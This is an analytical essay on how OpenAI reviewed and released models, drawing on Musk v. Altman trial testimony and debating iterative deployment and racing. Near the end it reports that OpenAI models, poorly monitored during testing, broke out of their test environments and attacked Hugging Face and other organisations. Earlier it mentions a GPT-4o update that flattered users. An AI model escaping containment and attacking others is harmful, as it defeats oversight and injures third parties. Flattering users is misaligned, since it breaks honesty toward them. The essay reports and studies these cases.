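The witnesses and reporters describe four failures to inform or to review, and only one of them concerns ChatGPT.

| Episode | Date | What went wrong | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT launch | 30 November 2022 | Outside directors did not know beforehand | Sworn testimony of Toner and Zilis |
| GPT-4 test in India | 2022, month unclear | Microsoft did not wait for the joint review | Journalism and a book; raised at the trial |
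| Three GPT-4 enhancements | Winter 2022 | Altman told directors that all three had approval; one did | A book |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Autumn 2023 | Altman told Murati the model needed no review | Sworn testimony of Murati |

None of the reported testimony establishes whether ChatGPT went through the Deployment Safety Board. The process had existed for about a year when ChatGPT was released, and Microsoft's phrase "several frontier models" could include the GPT-3.5 series. ChatGPT also used a newly trained version of its model.

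A full review seems unlikely, though. The thresholds were based on what a model could do, and ChatGPT's makers thought it could do little that GPT-3.5 could not. Their accounts of the testing also do not mention a joint committee.

If OpenAI released ChatGPT without the review, it may still have followed its rules. The main change in November 2022 was that OpenAI offered a familiar model to far more people, which would not trigger a review process that begins only when a model becomes more capable.

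### What the oaths and cross-examination added

Toner's claim about Twitter had been public for two years. By repeating it under oath, she risked a perjury charge if it was false and gave OpenAI's lawyers a chance to disprove it. Murati also testified at the trial that when OpenAI was developing its GPT models, there was no sense that anyone could make money from them. This supports the recollection of Cameron, the policy employee Shevlane interviewed, that the API did not begin as a commercial project.

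Zilis's testimony seemed less convincing under questioning. Sarah Eddy, a lawyer for OpenAI, repeatedly compared her answers with her earlier deposition, and some differed slightly. Zilis recalled messages she had not remembered at the deposition, and explained that she had since reviewed the documents many times. "Your long-lost memories have since been recovered," Eddy said. Zilis also had closer ties to Musk than any other director. Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (2026) notes that she works for his company Neuralink and is the mother of four of his children. ABC7 Bay Area's *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that she was at first a co-plaintiff but withdrew before the trial. OpenAI alleged that while she was on its board she knew Musk was planning a competitor.

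Zilis's word alone would therefore be weak evidence that the whole board was extremely concerned. She and Toner agree on the simpler point that the outside directors did not know about the launch, and the two had no obvious shared interest. Toner voted to dismiss Altman in November 2023, while Zilis, who had left the board by then, sent him a kind message.

OpenAI's lawyers obtained several concessions, most of which concerned Musk's legal claims:

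- Zilis knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or never to set up a for-profit subsidiary.
- She had voted for the 2023 contract under which Microsoft invested $10 billion, the deal Musk said had "stole[n] the charity".
- Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who testified for Musk, accepted that OpenAI needed a great deal of computing power to develop commercial products. She added that it was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission".

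The vote on the Microsoft contract is the most relevant to releases. One director says she was extremely concerned about ChatGPT's launch, yet within months she approved the money that let OpenAI sell such products on a much larger scale. Her complaint was about communication, so she may have seen no contradiction, but her concern evidently did not make her resist the company's commercial direction.

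Other witnesses had interests too. Toner and McCauley left the board when Altman returned, and Murati now runs a rival company. Altman was defending his job. Schizer charged $1,500 an hour and estimated he had earned $300,000 to $375,000 from the case. As an expert, he assumed Molo's version of the facts was true and gave his opinion of it, so his testimony is not evidence of what happened.

Witnesses may also misremember events. In his deposition (*Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript*), Sutskever could not remember whether Adam D'Angelo alone or three outside directors together had asked him to collect screenshots about Altman, even though that request led to one of the most dramatic weeks of his career. Toner had much less to remember, and people often recall where they were when they heard surprising news, but they can more easily misremember how strongly the board reacted or exactly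 what Altman said about the lawyers.

The lawyers also asked only questions that served their case. Musk's side wanted to show that Altman was dishonest, and OpenAI's side wanted to show that Musk was a jealous competitor. On the morning of Altman's testimony, Musk's lawyers asked to put questions about AI safety, and the judge warned them about contempt of court. OpenAI called witnesses who denied that it had abandoned its safety commitments. Miller (2026) reported that one of them, OpenAI's "chief futurist", recalled that Musk had called him a "jackass" for questioning Musk's commitment to safety at a company meeting. This story is about Musk's behavior and doesn't show how OpenAI released its models.

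As a result, the trial produced far more evidence about what Altman told directors and executives than about what safety staff told him. Campbell could have testified about the staff's side, but most of her reported testimony concerned 2023 and 2024, when Altman returned with a new board and OpenAI closed the team she worked on.

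## Arguments for and against releasing early

The Musk trial produced little evidence of what safety staff told Altman before a release. Some of them may have had no objections, because OpenAI argued that releasing a system early was safer. In what the company calls iterative deployment, it releases systems early and in steps, learns from how people use them, and makes corrections. In March 2022 eight employees, including Miles Brundage and Jan Leike, wrote in *Lessons learned* that deployment had taught OpenAI about safety and misuse "far more than would have been possible through research alone".

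This argument linked making money with improving safety, two aims that often conflict. A product earns money when people use it, and if the argument is right, the company also learns from that use how to make the next product safer. An employee who wanted to delay a release then had to explain why OpenAI should give up both the revenue and what it would learn about safety.

### The argument and its versions

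The argument has three premises and a conclusion:

1. A company cannot foresee all of a system's harms by testing it in a laboratory.
2. Small, early releases reveal those harms while they are still limited.
3. The company can withdraw or restrict access if the harms turn out to be serious.
4. Therefore, releasing early and in steps is safer than waiting and releasing a stronger system all at once.

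When OpenAI launched the API in 2020, it relied mainly on the third premise. In 2023 it stated the first premise, writing that "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", and it repeated this to the US government a year later.

Altman wrote in a 2023 essay on OpenAI's plans that the balance between the benefits and dangers of deployment could shift at some point, in which case the company would change its plans significantly. He listed "accelerating an unsafe race" among the dangers. The passage, quoted in the forum post *Comments on OpenAI's "Planning for AGI and beyond"*, gives no test for recognising such a shift.

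After the release of GPT-4, Kara Swisher reminded Altman on her podcast, *On With Kara Swisher*, of his usual argument that it is better to test AI gradually while the stakes are relatively low. "Relatively is the key word," he replied. He added that OpenAI was much more cautious about deployment than it had been a few years earlier, because its systems were much more powerful. This claim is hard to reconcile with the release of ChatGPT a few months before, without the waiting list or the limits on use that OpenAI had imposed on GPT-3.

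In a Stanford University talk published by STVP (2024), Altman said that OpenAI would have to release more capable models in smaller steps and watch their use more closely. He admitted that it was "not super obvious to us yet how to do that". The boldest argument for early release came in March 2025 in OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, which states that deployment "aids rather than opposes safety" if AI improves gradually. It adds that early release gives society time to adapt and brings people the benefits of AI sooner.

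The three premises do not establish the conclusion by themselves. Releasing early is safer only if its lessons prevent more harm later than the release causes, both directly and by making rivals hurry. The premises give reasons to think that the lessons prevent a lot of harm and that the release does little harm directly, but they do not address the harm from making rivals hurry.

### What early releases reveal

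Customers misused GPT-3 in ways that staff had not foreseen, which supports the premise that laboratory testing cannot find every problem. But that premise justifies an early release only if the company has already found most of what laboratory testing can find, and OpenAI's final round of tests on ChatGPT lasted about two weeks.

The second premise holds for harms the company can see, but OpenAI's monitoring missed Liam Porr's blog. A company may therefore learn more about clumsy misuse than careful misuse from an early release.

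A small release may also be a poor guide to a large one, as releasing the API did not show OpenAI how people would react to ChatGPT. In an interview some weeks after ChatGPT's launch, Altman said he didn't know why the chatbot had surprised people so much, given that its model had already been in the API, according to *Transcript of Sam Altman’s interview touching on AI safety*.

A case from 2026 supports the argument better. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model it had trained to work on a task for a long time. During limited internal use, the model failed in ways that existing tests had not caught, and OpenAI paused access. Staff turned the failures into new tests, and OpenAI reports that improving the model's results on them also made it behave more safely in real use. The company then restored limited access and concluded that the experience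 had reinforced the value of iterative deployment.

This is good evidence for exposing a system to real work gradually, but weaker evidence for releasing it to the public. The people who found the problems were using the model inside OpenAI, so the company learned what it needed without putting customers at risk. It could also switch the model off without disappointing paying customers.

The argument also depends on the next system resembling the current one closely enough for the lessons to carry over. Robert Trager, co-director of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, doubted this in an interview for *OpenAI’s ex-policy lead accuses the company of ‘rewriting’ its AI safety history* (Nolan, 2025). He said that iterative deployment works best when a company releases often and changes little each time, and that some of OpenAI's future systems could differ greatly from earlier ones. OpenAI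 partly concedes the point in its 2025 statement, calling lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive".

Even if models improve gradually, the number of people using them may jump, as it did with ChatGPT.

### How a release affects rivals

*Decoding Intentions*, by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, deals with the cost that the three premises leave out. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, published it in October 2023, while Toner was still a director of OpenAI. The paper is about how governments and companies can show that they mean what they say about AI. It recommends "costly signals", statements or actions for which the sender will pay a price if it fails to follow through. The price may be political, financial or a loss of reputation. The paper distinguishes four kinds:

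- **Tying hands** means making a public commitment, such as a promise to test models.
- **Sunk costs** are costs that the sender accepts from the start, such as building facilities for testing.
- **Installment costs** fall in the future, as when a company commits itself to years of outside verification.
- **Reducible costs** come up front but may shrink later, as with investment in models that people can interpret more easily.

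Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that researchers who wanted to understand GPT-4's risks welcomed the detailed system card OpenAI published with the model. They judged the card less successful as a sign of OpenAI's commitment to safety, because the launch of ChatGPT four months earlier had overshadowed it. Competitors had begun to speed up their safety and ethics reviews or go around them, and Google had created a "green lane" for releasing products faster.

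Anthropic, by contrast, had held back its chatbot Claude until another company released something similar. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner counted the income Anthropic might have lost by waiting as an installment cost. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes their view that Anthropic had shown it was willing to avoid the "frantic corner-cutting" that ChatGPT appeared to spur.

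The paper's best evidence is Google's green lane, a concrete change in how another company reviewed its products. The contrast with Anthropic is less convincing. Holding Claude back did not prevent a race, since a rumour about Anthropic's chatbot reportedly led Altman to rush ChatGPT's release. Holding back also works as a signal only if people can see it, and Anthropic did not explain its reasons until afterwards.

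A defender of early release can reply that another company would soon have launched a popular chatbot anyway. Paul Christiano, who thought ChatGPT had brought AGI forward by a few weeks at most, would put *r* fairly low. But his estimate covers only timing. If rivals also weaken their safety reviews, a release can do harm even if it hardly changes when powerful AI arrives.

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI calls ChatGPT's release a "Rorschach test". It says people who expected AI to advance in a sudden leap saw the release as bad for safety, while those who expected gradual progress saw a chance to learn. This leaves out the objection that releasing early pushes rivals to race. That objection applies even if progress is gradual, because a race shortens the time between advances and gives society less time to adapt.

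### Altman's complaint about the paper

Altman objected to the paper, according to a New York Times report summarised in Al-Sibai's *OpenAI’s Board Was Apparently Seething With Rage Before Sacking Altman*. He wrote in an email that he and Toner were not "on the same page on the damage of all this". He thought the paper put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. "Any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight," he wrote. Toner defended the paper as an academic work on policy.

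Most chief executives would object if a director praised a competitor in print, and Altman was right that Toner's position gave her words extra weight. But in the quoted parts of his email, he writes about the damage to OpenAI and does not dispute that ChatGPT had made rivals hurry. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner wrote that the company had intended ChatGPT to be a relatively inconspicuous preview, so The Decoder goes too far when it describes the paper as accusing OpenAI of deliberately fuelling hype.

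Altman then tried to have Toner replaced, according to a source who spoke to the New Yorker. He met the other directors one at a time, and when they compared notes they found that he had wrongly presented some of them as supporting her removal. Altman reportedly called his approach "ham-fisted" but denied manipulating anyone. This happened after the releases of 2020 to 2022, so it cannot explain them, but it suggests that publicly raising the objection about rivals was risky even for a director, who had more protection than an employee.

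### Withdrawing a popular product

OpenAI has used its power to withdraw access. With Microsoft's help, it disrupted several state-linked hacking groups that were using GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 in cyberattacks. OpenAI told the US government that it could not have done this if it had published the models' weights. It can also withdraw a faulty version, as it did with an update that made GPT-4o flatter users.

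Withdrawing a whole product is much harder. Nick Turley recalls that the team planned to shut ChatGPT down after the holidays. If he is right, OpenAI dropped that plan because the chatbot was popular. Within two months of its release, closing it would have taken it away from tens of millions of people. Closing it also would not have undone the effect on competitors, who had already seen how many people wanted a chatbot. The third premise is therefore sound for single users and faulty updates, but doubtful for a successful product.

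OpenAI's answer is to restrict the most dangerous systems before their release. In its 2025 statement, it suggests testing them in secure settings, limiting them to trusted users, or releasing tools the AI has developed instead of the AI itself. A year earlier, it told the government that it would not deploy a system whose risk it rated "High" or "Critical" unless safeguards lowered the rating to "Medium".

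Anthropic took a similar course in April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model that was unusually good at finding ways into computer systems. CPPPE's *The Deferral Trap* recounts that the company published a 244-page system card but did not release the model to the public. It gave access to selected technology partners so that they could improve their defences before attackers had anything comparable.

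Such restrictions are sensible, but a company that withholds a model because it might be too dangerous concedes that public release is not always the right way to find out how dangerous a model is.

### The dispute over GPT-2

OpenAI also used its own history to support iterative deployment. In the 2025 statement, it said it had once expected AGI to arrive in a single jump, from systems that solved toy problems to one that changed the world. On that view, a company can learn little from its existing systems and can only practise for AGI's arrival by treating weak systems with "outsized caution", which OpenAI said was how it had approached GPT-2. It now saw the first AGI as one point in a series of increasingly useful systems, and said it could learn from each one how to make the next one safe.

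Brundage, who had left OpenAI by then, praised most of the statement but accused the company of rewriting the history of GPT-2, having been closely involved in the discussions about its release. As Nolan reports, he wrote on X that the release was "100% consistent" with iterative deployment because OpenAI had published the model in steps and shared what it learned at each one. He also wrote that none of the caution had depended on expecting a sudden leap to AGI.

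The record mostly supports Brundage, though "none of it" is too strong. In February 2019 OpenAI justified withholding GPT-2 by citing fake news, impersonation and spam, and these dangers do not depend on how AGI arrives. But Cameron, of the policy team, also wanted the field to practise restraint before it really mattered, which resembles OpenAI's later explanation. He mentioned "discontinuous jumps in capability" too, but that does not show that he wanted to withhold GPT-2 because of them. Practice in restraint would be useful whether AGI came suddenly or gradually. Brundage's description also makes the release sound more planned than it was, since OpenAI adopted the staged release only after deciding to withhold the full model.

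OpenAI's sentence about its earlier caution appears in two versions. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On OpenAI's Safety and Alignment Philosophy*, quotes OpenAI as saying that the old view led to "a level of caution disproportionate to their apparent power". On its current page, OpenAI says that safety lessons "come from" treating systems with outsized caution. If OpenAI revised the sentence, it made its earlier caution sound less like a mistake.

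Brundage was more worried about the future than about GPT-2. He thought the passage set up a burden of proof under which people would dismiss concerns as alarmist and OpenAI would "just keep shipping" unless someone had overwhelming evidence of imminent danger. The rest of the statement does not go that far, since OpenAI also writes that the best time to act is before a risk fully materialises and that some future models may be too risky to release widely. Still, employees argue from precedent, and if the company's best-known act of caution counts as an overreaction, the next person who proposes a delay will have a harder time making the case.

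Other critics objected to the policy itself. Hamza Chaudhry of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, told Nolan that gradual rollouts could expose the world to harmful abilities before a company had dealt with them, and called OpenAI's approach "reckless experimenting on the public". That describes ChatGPT better than DALL·E 2, which OpenAI first showed to a few hundred people. Gary Marcus, a retired professor of psychology at New York University, dismissed the statement as marketing. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

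### Who can act on the lessons

A release can reveal a great deal, but it makes the next system safer only if someone with authority uses the information. OpenAI's staff could use it to change the rules for GPT-3's customers, as they did after AI Dungeon, but had much less say over whether and when OpenAI released its own products.

The nonprofit board had the authority to slow a release but often lacked the information it needed to decide. According to ITPro's *Former OpenAI exec claims ‘toxic atmosphere’ and ‘outright lying’ prompted Altman coup*, Toner said that Altman had repeatedly misinformed the directors about the company's few formal safety processes, making it "basically impossible" for them to know how well those processes worked. OpenAI replied that a later review had found that the board did not dismiss Altman over such concerns. This finding about the directors' motives does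 not show that the information they received was accurate.

Staff could also take their concerns to the board. Willison (2023) quotes a New York Times report that a senior scientist and other researchers asked the board to push Altman out, failed, and then left to found Anthropic.

OpenAI later lost people who might have used the lessons to make changes. When Leike resigned in 2024, he wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products". That August, Daniel Kokotajlo, a former governance researcher, told Fortune that nearly half of the staff who had worked on the long-term risks of AI had left. Both men had left in disagreement with the company, but OpenAI could have corrected Kokotajlo's count if it was wrong.

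In September 2026 the New York Times reported that two OpenAI employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of new models during testing, and that the executives had told them the tests must move quickly so that the models could come out on time (republished in Business Standard as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, 2026). The models later broke out of their test environments and attacked the AI company Hugging Face and other organisations. In October, OpenAI dismissed the safety researchers Mikita Balesni, Jasmine Wang and Tomek Korbak. The three said their dismissal would make colleagues afraid to raise concerns, and OpenAI replied that they had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information (CBS News, *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*).
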